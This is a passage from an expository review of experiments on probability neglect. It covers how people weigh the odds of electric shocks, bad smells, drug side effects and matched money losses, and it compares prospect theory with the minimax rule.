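In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked the Harvard students for the lowest payment they would accept to face either a 1% or a 100% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The shock would come either straight after that day's class or after a class a year later. A student who asked for less than a price set by the experimenters would take part and receive the experimenters' price. This rule gives students a reason to answer honestly, because a student who misstates her lowest price may miss a payment she would have been glad to take or get a shock for less than she thinks is enough.

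| Chance of the shock | Shock today: mean (median) | Shock in a year: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $661.41 ($50), 23 students | $824.05 ($50), 21 students |
| 100% | $1,283.33 ($50), 12 students | $1,966.43 ($100), 14 students |

Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no statistically significant difference between the demands at the two probabilities and took this as confirmation of probability neglect. However, students facing a certain shock asked on average for about twice as much as those facing a 1% chance. A few enormous demands account for the high averages. In a group of 12, one student who asks for $10,000 adds more than $800 to the mean. This is a good reason to prefer the medians and the rank-based tests that Zeckhauser and Sunstein chose, which depend on the order of the demands, not their size.

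Finding no significant difference between groups this small does not establish that there is none. If a typical student's demand differed from the middle of her group by a factor of five, a test comparing 12 students with 23 would miss a true threefold difference about half the time. The results are therefore compatible with either complete neglect or a modest response to probability.

They do rule out a response anywhere near proportional to the probability. If $50 is the right price for a certain shock, the right price for a 1% chance of one is 50 cents. At least half of the students facing the 1% chance asked for $50 or more, a hundred times that amount. The gap is large enough to show, without a significance test, that they were charging for something other than the expected pain. In general, showing that people don't respond to probability at all takes a larger sample than showing that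 they respond far less than they should.

Taken at face value, the equal medians for a shock that day fit poorly with Rottenstreich and Hsee's account. Their curve jumps just before certainty, so people should demand much more for a certain shock than for an unlikely one. In their own experiment, the median price almost tripled between 1% and 100%. The minimax rule fits the students' demands better, because the worst outcome is the same shock in both cases. But the median demand for a shock in a year doubled, and the two experiments also differed in method. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay, without any rule to reward honest answers, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein think this may have kept those prices low. People also commonly ask more to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it, and a student who dislikes the whole idea may name a round figure like $50 as the least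 she would consider for taking part.

The year's delay was meant to raise the students' anxiety. If people charge for the wait as well as the shock, they should demand more for a year of waiting than for an hour. The median demand for a 1% chance of a shock was $50 in both cases, and none of the differences between today and next year came close to statistical significance. This gives a little evidence against the idea that people price their fear of waiting, though Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may just be bad at imagining how anxious they will be. Impatience could also have hidden an effect, since most people would rather put off something unpleasant.

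The experiment had no group that priced a money loss. The students might have asked for nearly the same amount to accept a 1% chance of a dull inconvenience, such as an hour of filling in forms, as to accept a 100% chance of it. If so, fear of pain would explain little of the result.

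## Experiments with real shocks and real smells

Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants knew that nobody would actually shock them, which could have distorted the prices they said they would pay to avoid a shock. People who will never have to pay have little reason to work out what avoiding a 1% chance of a shock is worth to them, so they may name the first plausible figure. If so, real shocks should make them more sensitive to the odds. But an imagined shock may also arouse much less fear than a real one, in which case real shocks should make people less sensitive to the odds.

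Some evidence suggests that people underestimate unpleasant feelings when they only imagine them. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, Kang and Camerer (2013) asked 27 people to bid between $0 and $4 to avoid eating foods such as pigs' feet and canned oysters. The average bid was $1.63 when people only imagined having to eat the food and $1.92 when they might really have to. Kang and Camerer suggest that people who aren't currently disgusted underestimate how much disgust will affect them. The real bids always came second, so repetition may have contributed to the difference. Imagined answers can also overstate what people will do. In work by FeldmanHall and colleagues that Kang and Camerer cite, participants said they would give up more money to spare other people mild shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Neither result shows how real consequences affect sensitivity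 to probability.

### Heart rates before a shock

The older experiments on anticipation used real shocks but usually gave people nothing to decide. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, participants waited through a countdown, knowing the chance of a painful shock at the end, while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Stronger shocks aroused people more. In several studies, including one by Elliott in 1975, the probability of the shock did not affect their arousal unless it was zero.

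These measures can detect other influences on fear. Breznitz told people that a strong shock would come in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and those told 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups. So heart rate before a shock seems to depend on how bad the shock will be and how soon it will come, but hardly at all on how likely it is.

People may still consider the odds when they make a choice, even if their bodies react as strongly to an unlikely shock as to a likely one. Bracing for a shock takes little effort, so it may make sense to prepare fully even when the shock is unlikely. Uncertainty may also be arousing in itself. Someone's heart might then beat as fast before a 50% chance of a shock as before a certain one, even if she would pay twice as much to avoid the certain one. Researchers have to give people a choice to find out whether they ignore the odds when choosing.

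### Choosing between real shocks

In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave electric shocks to 37 people lying in a brain scanner with electrodes on one foot. The researchers found the weakest shock each person could feel and the strongest they could bear, then used four strengths set at 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way between the two.

A pie chart showed the strength and the chance of each possible shock. In the first 120 trials, participants just waited eight seconds to find out whether the shock would come. Chances of 1/6, 1/3, 2/3, 5/6 and 1 came up equally often, so each participant received about 72 shocks before making any choices. Participants then made 60 choices between a stronger shock at a lower chance and a weaker shock at a higher chance, and experienced the outcome after each choice.

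The brain scans suggest that anticipation is sometimes more sensitive to probability than the heart rates imply. *Nonlinear neurobiological probability weighting functions for aversive outcomes* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2008) found that activity in several brain regions varied with the probability of the coming outcome, though mostly not in proportion to it. These responses predicted 79% of people's later choices.

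To estimate decision weights, Berns and colleagues used an earlier formula by Tversky and Kahneman, which has only one parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ affects both the flatness and the height of the curve, so its values are not directly comparable with those from the two-parameter formula. The median γ was 0.685, which gives a curve very similar to that of the two-parameter formula with a γ of about 0.63 and a δ of about 0.83. Earlier studies of hypothetical money losses, using the same measure, had found medians of 0.69 and 0.70.

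The table compares this median curve with the least sensitive participant's curve (γ = 0.27) and the curve that fits Rottenstreich and Hsee's prices for an imagined shock.

| Chance of the shock | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shocks, median γ | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Real shocks, lowest γ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Imagined shock | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1 |

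As the chance rises fivefold, from 1/6 to 5/6, the weight on the median curve triples, while the weight for the imagined shock barely rises. The typical participant was therefore far from neglecting probability. But participants varied widely. For 6 of the 37, the weight less than doubled over the same range, and the least sensitive participant's curve is nearly flat until it jumps at certainty. At the other extreme, five had a γ compatible with exact weighting (γ = 1) but not with the usual 0.69.

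The method may have made people look somewhat more sensitive to the odds than they were. Berns and colleagues ranked all 20 combinations of strength and chance for each person, which required comparing 190 pairs. Participants made choices for only 60 of these pairs. For the other 130, the researchers assumed that people would prefer a lower chance of the same shock, a weaker shock at the same chance, or an option that was better in both respects. These assumptions are reasonable, but they would make even someone who ignored the odds in all 60 choices appear to care about them.

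The choices provide a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when the chances in both are doubled. A pair of choices that breaks this rule is called a *common-ratio violation*. For example, someone might prefer a 1/3 chance of a weaker shock to a 1/6 chance of a stronger one, but prefer a 1/3 chance of the stronger shock to a 2/3 chance of the weaker one.

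The median curve can produce this reversal. It gives a 1/3 chance 1.51 times the weight of a 1/6 chance, and a 2/3 chance 1.61 times the weight of a 1/3 chance. If the stronger shock seems 1.55 times as bad as the weaker one, the weaker shock is the better choice in the first pair and the stronger shock in the second.

Each participant had six opportunities to commit a violation and committed 1.95 on average. Random choices would produce three on average. Of the 37 people, 25 reversed their choice at least once in the direction of the example and 17 at least once in the opposite direction, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049, one-tailed). Some of the violations may therefore have been slips. Someone who followed the minimax rule would have chosen the weaker shock every time and committed no violations.

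A later study of pain also suggests that people take the odds into account. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, Loued‐Khenissi, Martin‐Brevet and colleagues (2022) threatened people with pain from a heat laser, at stated chances between 10% and 90%. Participants could try to buy either a gamble that halved the chance of pain or a sure reduction in its intensity, for themselves or for someone else. They gambled less as the expected pain (intensity times probability) rose. Expected pain varied mostly with the odds, because the probability varied ninefold while the researchers scored the two intensities as 2 and 3.

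### Smells matched to money

Neither pain study included a money loss for comparison. In *Money does not stink*, von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020) gave the same people choices about bad smells and about losing money. Sixty students in Geneva sniffed eight unpleasant smells, including old socks, sweat and faeces, and named the most they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. The researchers excluded 12 students who gave fewer than three different prices above zero, which left 48.

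For each student, the researchers usually picked four smells that the student would pay different amounts to avoid, and made 42 pairs of gambles from them. The worse smell always had the lower probability. A student who would pay 8 francs to avoid one smell and 3 francs to avoid another might choose between a 10% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the second. In another part of the experiment, she would choose between a 10% chance of losing 8 francs and a 60% chance of losing 3. At the end, the researchers picked one of her decisions at random and carried it out.

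Students risked the worse outcome in 72% of the money choices but only 56% of the smell choices. They also chose the option with the better expected value less often for smells than for money (69% compared with 77%). Even where most students avoided the larger money loss, they generally avoided the worse smell more often. Random errors would instead have pulled the smell choices towards an even split.

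When von Helversen and colleagues fitted cumulative prospect theory to the choices, γ was lower for smells than for money. The evidence for this difference was fairly strong, as the data were 27 times as likely if γ differed as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 27). They found no credible difference in elevation, the curvature of the value function or how consistently people chose.

The students clearly took the odds of the smells into account. If they had followed the minimax rule, none would have risked the worse smell, but 85% preferred a 10% chance of the worst smell to a 99% chance of the second worst. The next table averages the results over the six pairings of smells or losses.

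| Chance of the worse outcome and of the milder one | Risked the larger money loss | Risked the worse smell |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 38% | 28% |
| 20% and 40% | 62% | 37% |
| 30% and 70% | 68% | 47% |
| 30% and 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% and 60% | 77% | 61% |
| 2% and 50% | 84% | 71% |
| 10% and 99% | 86% | 71% |

Between the first row and the last, the share who risked the worse outcome rises by 48 percentage points for money and by 42 for smells. Most of the difference between the two columns reflects a general reluctance to risk the worse smell, whatever the odds. Either a flatter weighting curve or prices that understate how much worse the worst smells were than the others can produce this reluctance.

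Mistaken prices are a less likely explanation because a student who lost a smell gamble could pay her stated price instead of smelling the odour, as 4 of the 11 losers did. If the smell was worse than its price, paying would leave her no worse off than the matching money loss. Students who kept this in mind had no reason to be more cautious about smells than about money. But they may not have thought that far ahead, or the idea of the smell may have put them off anyway.

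### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Berns and colleagues concluded that people weight probabilities in much the same way whether they face pain or a loss of money. The smell study by von Helversen and colleagues suggests otherwise, but the results differ mainly on money, which only the smell study tested. Its curve for smells looked more like the published curves for money than its own money curve did. In both studies, people gave moderately distorted weights to the odds of something unpleasant. Von Helversen and colleagues found a difference because their participants were unusually sensitive to the odds of losing money.

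Von Helversen and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because each student saw only four losses, which made the probabilities stand out. Berns and colleagues also used only four strengths of shock. If they had added matched money losses, people might have been more sensitive to the odds of those losses too, and the two studies might have agreed. This seems the best explanation for the disagreement, but confirming it would require an experiment that adds those money losses.

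The shocks and the money losses were not matched in value. The shocks had no price, so the published money losses may have been worth much more or much less to people than the shocks were. Cumulative prospect theory reduces this problem by estimating value and probability weights separately, but it assumes that the weights do not change with the size of the stakes.

Differences in intensity probably don't explain the conflicting results. The strongest shocks were close to the most that people could bear, whereas the analysis excluded a fifth of the students because they would pay too little to avoid the smells. If stronger feeling makes people less sensitive to probability, the shocks should have shown the effect more clearly. Repetition might have offset the effect of intensity. After 72 shocks, participants knew exactly what they were facing and had seen how often each pie chart led to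 a shock, while the students sniffed each smell once and learned the result of only one decision.

The probabilities also covered different ranges, from 1/6 to certainty for shocks and from 2% to 99% for smells. The narrower range for shocks makes small distortions harder to detect, but a curve as flat as the one for imagined shocks would have been hard to miss. The shock study provides limited evidence about rare disasters because it included no probability below 1/6, and even the smell study included none below 2%.

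The smell study also doesn't show whether feeling caused the difference. The students saw the losses as sums of money and the smells as names and pictures, so the lack of a price, which is McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's explanation, could have made the odds of a smell harder to use. Other experiments with real outcomes don't settle the question. Von Helversen and colleagues describe one by Krawczyk, in which people gambled for money or vouchers. When the stakes were high, people weighted the odds differently for vouchers than for money. If strong feeling were the cause, this difference should have been larger for the more exciting vouchers, which came from a leisure company, but it was larger for vouchers from a discount supermarket.

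## Choices between medicines and matched money losses

The smell study matched each student's money losses to her own prices. Pachur and colleagues had used the same kind of matching in 2014 to study choices between medicines, and several later teams have followed their design. The design has a clear advantage over the kiss and shock experiments because the same person chooses among upsetting outcomes and among equally valuable sums of money, at many different probabilities.

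### How the matching works

Students at the University of Basel first imagined having an illness that two drugs treated equally well. One drug always caused a particular side effect and the other caused none. The students said how much more they would pay for a packet of the drug without the side effect. They did this for 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss.

In an example from Pachur and colleagues, a participant would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. She later chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In a separate part of the experiment, she chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25 francs.

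The expected loss is 3 francs for the fever and 2.50 francs for the insomnia. If she minimises expected loss, she will choose the insomnia drug and the chance of losing 25 francs. If she follows the minimax rule, she will choose the fever drug and the chance of losing 20 francs. Under either rule, her choice of drug matches her choice of money loss. If she picks the fever drug but risks the 25 francs, she has reversed her preference in the direction that probability neglect predicts.

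Using each student's own price matters because prices varied widely. The middle 90% of prices for avoiding memory loss ran from 9 to 400 francs, so the median of 50 francs would have been a poor match for many students. The students also rated how upset each outcome would make them on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, side effects scored about 1.8 points higher than losing the matching amounts of money, but the ratings overlapped. Students expected to be more upset by losing the amount matched to memory loss (7.5) than by trembling (5.3).

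### Reversed choices

Pachur and colleagues ran three studies. The first and third used side effects, and the second used pleasant outcomes, which were extras for a hotel holiday. For each student, the researchers worked out whether expected value or a rule that ignores probability better described her choices. That rule was minimax for losses and *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome whatever the odds, for the hotel extras. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for money and the second is for side effects or hotel extras.

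| | Study 1: side effects, 40 students | Study 2: hotel extras, 80 students | Study 3: side effects, 96 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices reversed between matched problems | 46% | 37% | 43% |
| Choices of the option with the better expected value | 61%, 49% | 84%, 71% | 72%, 57% |
| Students best described by expected value | 60%, 30% | 94%, 59% | 73%, 20% |
| Students best described by minimax or maximax | 5%, 45% | 4%, 39% | 21%, 76% |
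| Students described by neither | 35%, 25% | 1%, 3% | 6%, 4% |

The reversals alone prove little, since a student who chose by coin toss would reverse about half of her choices. Their direction is more informative. Pachur and colleagues found that in problems where the two rules disagreed, 86% of the reversals in each side-effect study followed expected value for money and minimax for drugs. If the reversals had come from slips that were equally frequent in both parts, about half would have gone each way.

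Slips that were common only in the drug choices could still produce this pattern. If a student follows expected value in 90% of her money choices but chooses drugs at random, 90% of her reversals will go in the direction expected under probability neglect. The last row of the table is the best evidence against this explanation. In Study 3, random choice described the drug choices of only 4% of students at least as well as either rule did. In Study 1 the figure was 25%, so the evidence there is much weaker.

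The classification also rests on few choices, because the two rules disagreed in only about five of the 13 drug problems each student faced. Students labeled "expected value" did not necessarily work out expected values. If the classified students in Study 3 had followed their rules perfectly, they would have chosen the money option with the better expected value nearly 90% of the time on average, but they chose it 72% of the time.

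The prices students gave may also have been inaccurate. In the fever example, if avoiding insomnia were worth more than 30 francs to the student, rather than 25, the fever drug would have the lower expected loss. People could easily be wrong by that much when naming a round figure for an imaginary packet of pills. The worse side effect usually had the lower probability, so if students tended to underprice the worst side effects, careful decision-makers would appear to follow minimax.

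Pachur and colleagues repeated the classification using the ratings of upset instead of the prices, and the results hardly changed. This is only a partial answer, because the ratings separate the worst outcomes from the milder ones even less than the prices do. The median price for avoiding memory loss was five times the price for avoiding fatigue, but the average upset rating for memory loss was only 2.3 times the rating for fatigue.

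### Which boxes people opened

Study 3 also tested whether people look at probabilities less when outcomes are upsetting. A computer program hid the outcomes and probabilities behind eight boxes, which students clicked to open. They opened probability boxes 5.53 times per problem for money and 4.00 times for drugs, a fall of 28%.

Students also opened outcome boxes 20% less often for drugs, 4.46 times compared with 5.58, so most of the change was a general reduction in searching. If openings of probability boxes had fallen by the same percentage, students would have opened them about 4.4 times per problem. The actual number was slightly lower, so attention to probability fell a little more than attention to outcomes.

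Students whose choices best fit minimax, a rule that ignores probabilities, still opened probability boxes 4.36 times per problem, compared with 5.20 times for those whose choices best fit expected value. Only four of the eight boxes held probabilities, so a typical student in the minimax group looked often enough to see all four. This fits the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, in which people read the probability but stay just as frightened, better than it fits the idea that strong feeling stops people from looking.

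The order in which students opened the boxes weakly supports the same conclusion as their choices. Calculating an expected value requires combining a drug's side effect with its probability, so a student doing this should move between boxes for the same drug, whereas a student applying minimax compares the side effects of the two drugs. Students made relatively more comparisons between options when choosing between drugs than when choosing between money losses, but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

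### Pleasant outcomes

In Study 2, students imagined that their employer had given them a basic one-week holiday and that they could enter a raffle for an extra, such as a sea view or a massage. They chose the option with the better expected value 13 percentage points less often for these extras than for money, a gap about as large as the one for side effects. But expected value still described most students' choices best, and only 39% fitted the rule that ignores probability.

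One possible reason is that the hotel extras aroused less additional feeling. They scored only about 1.1 points higher than their prices on the 10-point scale, compared with 1.8 for the side effects in Study 1. Another possible reason is that pleasant feelings may affect choices differently. Pachur and colleagues fitted cumulative prospect theory to the pooled choices in each study. In Study 3, probability sensitivity (γ) fell from 0.60 for money to almost zero for side effects. In Study 2, it was 0.60 for money and 0.62 for hotel extras, while elevation (δ) rose from 2.2 to 7.3.

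A higher curve with the same sensitivity matches what Rottenstreich and Shu expected if people savour the prospect of something pleasant. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pooled data may not describe any individual and other parameters also changed. Still, together with the failed replication of the kiss experiment, it makes the case for probability neglect much weaker for pleasant outcomes than for unpleasant ones.

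### Brain activity and sweat

People rated their upset after making the choices, so the ratings do not show that they felt anything while choosing. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) looked for more direct evidence by scanning the brains of 23 people in Oslo during 84 choices between drugs and 84 between matched money losses. The drugs' possible side effects were fatigue, insomnia, depression and memory problems, at probabilities from 5% to 98%.

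People reversed their preferences in 46% of cases, as in Study 1. Each person made enough choices for the researchers to fit prospect theory to individuals. Average γ was 0.77 for money and 0.43 for drugs, while average δ was 0.99 for money and 2.47 for drugs. The next table gives the weights these averages imply.

| Chance of the bad outcome | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for money losses | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
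| Weight for side effects | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

As the chance rises from 5% to 95%, the weight rises about tenfold for money but only a little more than twofold for side effects. The curve for side effects is flatter and higher. A typical person in this study therefore responded to the odds of a side effect, but much less than to the odds of losing money. Of the 23 people, 19 had a lower γ for drugs than for money, and 6 had a γ of 0.15 or less for drugs, which is close to neglect in the strict sense.

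In the scans, the amygdala, a region that many earlier studies link to fear, was more active when people chose between drugs. When people chose between money losses, other regions were more active, including the supramarginal gyrus towards the back of the brain. Activity there also rose with the decision weights that the researchers had estimated from people's choices. After comparing these locations with a large database of earlier imaging studies, Suter and colleagues concluded that choices about money relied more on calculation, and choices about drugs more on emotion and personal memories.

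The amygdala evidence supports the assumption that drug choices arouse more feeling at the time. The evidence about calculation is harder to interpret because a money problem contains more numbers than a drug problem, which could make regions involved in arithmetic more active even if neither problem aroused any feeling. Suter and colleagues also describe their inferences from brain regions to mental processes as a first exploration, since the same region can be involved in many kinds of thought.

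In *The Role of Future-Oriented Affect in Decision-Making*, Philips (2025) measured emotional arousal through skin conductance, which changes with slight sweating. The analysis covered 57 people in Luxembourg, some of whom produced no usable skin response. Responses were larger on average when people chose between drugs than when they chose between matched money losses, and the same people showed the affect gap in their choices.

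The difference in skin responses was only just significant, and people did not respond on every trial, so Philips calls for further research to confirm it. The comparison is also between kinds of choice rather than between people, so arousal and neglect could both be higher in the drug problems even if the people who sweated most were no more likely to ignore the odds. To show that arousal causes the gap, researchers would have to vary people's arousal while keeping the side effects the same.

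### Does time pressure widen the gap?

Philips, Pachur and colleagues used time pressure to test the idea that strong feeling uses up mental capacity (*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, 2025). They asked 153 psychology students in Belgium to make 30 choices between drugs and 30 between matched money losses. They told 80 of the students to choose as fast as they could and the other 73 to take their time. If feeling had already used up much of the students' capacity, hurrying them should have made even more of them ignore probability when choosing drugs.

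The instruction made students faster, with a median of 3.0 seconds per choice compared with 4.8, but it did not change how they chose drugs. The researchers compared expected value with the *affect heuristic*, a rule much like minimax in which the student chooses the option whose worst outcome she rates as less upsetting, whatever its probability.

| Students best described by | Hurried | Not hurried |
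|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic, choosing drugs | 61% | 62% |
| Expected value, choosing money losses | 81% | 89% |

Under time pressure, the share of students who ignored probability when choosing drugs stayed at 62%, though it had plenty of room to rise. The gap between drug and money choices shrank slightly on two other measures, how often students chose the option with the better expected value and how often they took the riskier option. The first of these changes disappeared when the researchers removed problems in which one option was better in every respect.

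Students who could take their time also chose faster between drugs than between money losses. They seem to have found the drug choices easy, perhaps because they only had to decide which side effect they dreaded more. Struggling to weigh upsetting outcomes might have slowed them down.

These results count against the capacity explanation, but the time pressure was mild. There was no deadline, and the hurried students reported no more stress than the others. In several earlier experiments, time pressure made people rely on simpler rules for money, but here it had no clear effect on the money choices either. The students may have worked faster without running short of capacity. A more demanding test would have them remember a long number while they chose. If that made their money choices resemble their drug choices, the capacity explanation would regain much of its plausibility.

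Philips and colleagues suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret. A patient who develops memory loss may blame herself for choosing the drug that caused it, even if the risk was tiny. This would explain why giving people more time does not help, since they already know what they want to avoid. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not measure regret. It also doesn't explain why people wouldn't discount unlikely regret the way they discount an unlikely loss of money.

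### Older people and other outcomes

Most studies of the affect gap used students, who are young and well educated. Frank and Pachur compared 100 people aged 18 to 29 with 100 people aged 65 to 80 in *The affect gap in risky choice is similar for younger and older adults* (2025). Judged by expected value, both groups made worse choices between drugs than between matched money losses. They were also more averse to risk when choosing drugs and tended to give probability less weight. The affect gap was very similar in the two groups.

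The gap also appears in choices that don't involve medicines. *A pandemic-related affect gap in risky decisions for self and others* (Makani, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments, run in summer 2020 with 150 and 287 adults aged 21 to 82. Participants put a price on 14 unpleasant experiences of the COVID-19 pandemic, such as being unable to gather in groups, and then chose between risks of having them over the next year. In the first experiment, the odds of choosing the option with the better expected value were about half as high for these experiences as for matched money losses. In the second, they were a little over a third as high. The gap did not differ with age.

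The second experiment found a similar gap when people chose for a stranger. Makani and colleagues did not test which rule people followed, so their results extend the evidence for the affect gap but not necessarily for probability neglect. Some of the stated risks were also hard to believe, such as a 1% chance of worrying about exposure to the coronavirus. Someone who already worried about it every day might well have ignored the 1% and judged the probability from her own experience. Her choice would then look like neglect even though she had used a more realistic probability.

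### Hypothetical drugs and selected problems

The drug outcomes and money losses in these studies were all imaginary, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But as with imagined shocks, real consequences might have made people either more or less sensitive to the odds. In the study with real smells, most students risked the worst smell when it was unlikely enough, which nobody following minimax would do, whereas minimax described the drug choices of 76% of students in Study 3. But smells may be less upsetting than memory loss, so this contrast does not show that real consequences make people more sensitive to the odds.

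Pachur and colleagues also used unusual problems, pairing side effects and probabilities so that the drug with the worse side effect would usually have the better expected value. This made the two rules predict different choices more often, which was necessary to tell them apart. In ordinary life, the milder side effect may also be the less likely one, and a patient who ignored the odds would then choose correctly. Doctors therefore cannot use the share of reversed choices in the laboratory to estimate how often neglect leads patients to choose the wrong medicine.

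A reversal also doesn't always leave a person much worse off. In the imaging study, the researchers used prices from a pilot group to build the problems from pairs with similar expected values. For a participant whose own prices were close to those, the two options would have been nearly equally good. People reversed 46% of choices in that study, which is good evidence that they treated drugs and money differently but little evidence of how much harm the difference does.

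The best way to help patients depends on why the gap arises. As Pachur and colleagues point out, if patients give small chances too much weight, it might help for doctors to draw less attention to them. If patients ignore the chances, doctors should draw more attention to them, for instance with a picture of 100 people in which the 2 who would get the side effect are coloured.

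## Distorted weights or ignored probabilities: tests of rival models

To choose between these two kinds of help, a doctor needs to know whether patients give small chances too much weight or no weight at all. The doctor may not be able to tell from patients' choices, because a very flat weighting curve and the minimax rule lead to nearly the same choices.

### Why flat weighting looks like neglect

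Suppose a patient would pay 30 francs to avoid a fever and 50 francs to avoid dizziness. One drug has a 40% chance of causing fever, and another has a 2% chance of causing dizziness. The expected losses are 12 francs and 1 franc, but if she follows minimax, she takes the fever drug because fever is the milder outcome.

Under prospect theory, her choice depends on γ. This example assumes that δ is 1 and that she values losses in proportion to their size. At γ = 0.5, the 40% chance gets a weight of 0.45 and the 2% chance a weight of 0.125. The weighted losses are 13.5 francs for the fever drug and about 6 for the dizziness drug, so she takes the dizziness drug. At γ = 0.1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.40 and the weighted losses are about 15 and 20 francs, so she takes the fever drug. At any γ below about 0.24, she makes the same choice as she would if she ignored the odds.

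More extreme probabilities reduce this overlap. With a 98% chance of fever and a 0.3% chance of dizziness, she takes the fever drug only if γ is below about 0.10. But however extreme the probabilities are, some curve is flat enough to produce the minimax choice.

Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, also showed that prospect theory can closely fit choices made without using probabilities. They simulated a chooser who always followed minimax, then fitted the theory to the choices. In one set of problems, where the options differed widely in expected value, they obtained a γ of 0.05 and a δ for losses of 4.33. With these values, the weight of a loss rises only from 0.77 at a 1% chance to 0.84 at 99%. The fitted theory reproduced 94% of the choices.

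A low γ can also come from someone who uses the odds only some of the time. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2013), in *How Does Prospect Theory Reflect Heuristics’ Probability Sensitivity in Risky Choice?*, simulated choices made with the priority heuristic, in which a person first compares the smallest gain or loss that each option offers and considers the probabilities only if these amounts are close. The rule stayed the same and only the problems varied, yet the fitted γ was 1.00 when three quarters of the choices involved probabilities, 0.50 when half did and 0.32 when a quarter did. A γ of 0.32 could therefore mean that someone gives all odds a little weight, or that she ignores them in three problems out of four.

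### Forty-four problems

Suter and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish between the two accounts by using problems for which they usually predict different choices. Each of 82 students in Basel made 44 choices between drugs and 44 between matched money losses. In 40 of the drug problems, one drug had a milder but more likely side effect than the other. The researchers set the probabilities so that minimax predicted the choice of this drug and prospect theory usually predicted the choice of the other. In the drug problems, 42 students saw the side effects described only by name, while the other 40 also saw the price they had put on each one.

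Among the 42 people who saw no prices, γ averaged 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and δ averaged 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. The table gives the weights that these averages imply.

| Chance of the bad outcome | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for money losses | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Weight for side effects | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

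As the chance rises from 1% to 10%, the weight increases by a factor of 2.4 for money but only 1.35 for side effects. The lower γ and higher δ for side effects contribute about equally to this difference. Changing only γ from its value for money would give a factor of 1.7, and changing only δ would give 1.8.

These averages probably describe few of the students. Suter and colleagues allowed δ to vary between 0 and 10, and its standard deviation for side effects was 4.51. With an average of 5.58, the largest possible standard deviation is about 5, which would occur only if every student had a δ of either 0 or 10. Many students must therefore have had a δ close to 0 or 10.

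The test may not have separated the two accounts for every student. Suter and colleagues had checked that the accounts would make different predictions for any γ between 0.3 and 1, but the average γ for side effects was barely above 0.3, so some students must have been below that range. The check also assumed a δ of 1. In the fever example, raising δ to 5.58 would make prospect theory agree with minimax at any γ below about 0.45. The students' fitted value functions partly offset this, because they reduced the perceived difference between large and small losses.

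### The penalty for extra parameters

The researchers calculated how probable each student's choices were under each model to find out which model described that student best. They expressed this as a score called G², which is lower when the model fits better. A model that gives both options an equal chance in every choice scores 61 for 44 choices.

Prospect theory has an advantage in this comparison because it has four adjustable parameters. They are γ, δ, the curvature of the value function and a parameter for how consistently the person chooses the better option. Minimax has only the last of these. A model with more parameters can fit accidental patterns in the data, so the researchers added a penalty for each one, using the *Bayesian information criterion*:

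BIC = G² + k ln N

Here k is the number of parameters and N is the number of choices. Since ln 44 is about 3.8, the penalty is 15.1 points for prospect theory and 3.8 for minimax. Prospect theory therefore scores better only if its G² is more than 11.3 points lower, which means the student's choices must be over about 290 times as probable under prospect theory as under minimax.

| Model with the lowest BIC | Money, 42 students | Side effects without prices, same 42 | Money, 40 students | Side effects with prices, same 40 |
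|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 95% | 29% | 92.5% | 32.5% |
| Minimax | 0% | 31% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Neither better than a coin toss | 5% | 40% | 5% | 45% |

The shift between money and side effects is far too large to be due to chance, but the 31% for minimax depends heavily on the penalty for extra parameters. Prospect theory can imitate minimax with a nearly flat weighting curve, so it should rarely fit anyone's choices much worse. Minimax wins mainly when prospect theory's extra parameters improve the fit too little to offset the penalty. This is a sensible reason to prefer minimax, but it doesn't show that these 13 students gave the odds no weight.

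For the typical student in the minimax group, the evidence was moderate, favouring minimax over the next best model by a factor of about 6, or 3.6 points of BIC. The Akaike criterion, a common alternative, penalises each parameter by only 2 points. Using it would improve prospect theory's score relative to minimax by more than 5 points, so many of these students might change groups. For money, the evidence for prospect theory was overwhelming, with a typical factor of over 41,000.

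The penalty also helps explain why neither model described 40% of the students. Prospect theory's average G² for side effects was 44.3, and the penalty raises it to 59.4, which is barely better than the coin toss. A student who weighed the odds but chose a little less consistently than average would therefore have been counted as fitting neither model.

Pachur and colleagues gave the same kind of problems to 80 other people and replaced prospect theory with a simpler rival, expected value. They found fewer people whom no model described. For side effects, expected value described 51% of people best, minimax 36% and neither 12.5%. This suggests that many of the students whom no model described in the earlier study were weighing the odds in some rough way. However, the two studies used different statistical methods, and the students in the earlier study may have chosen less carefully.

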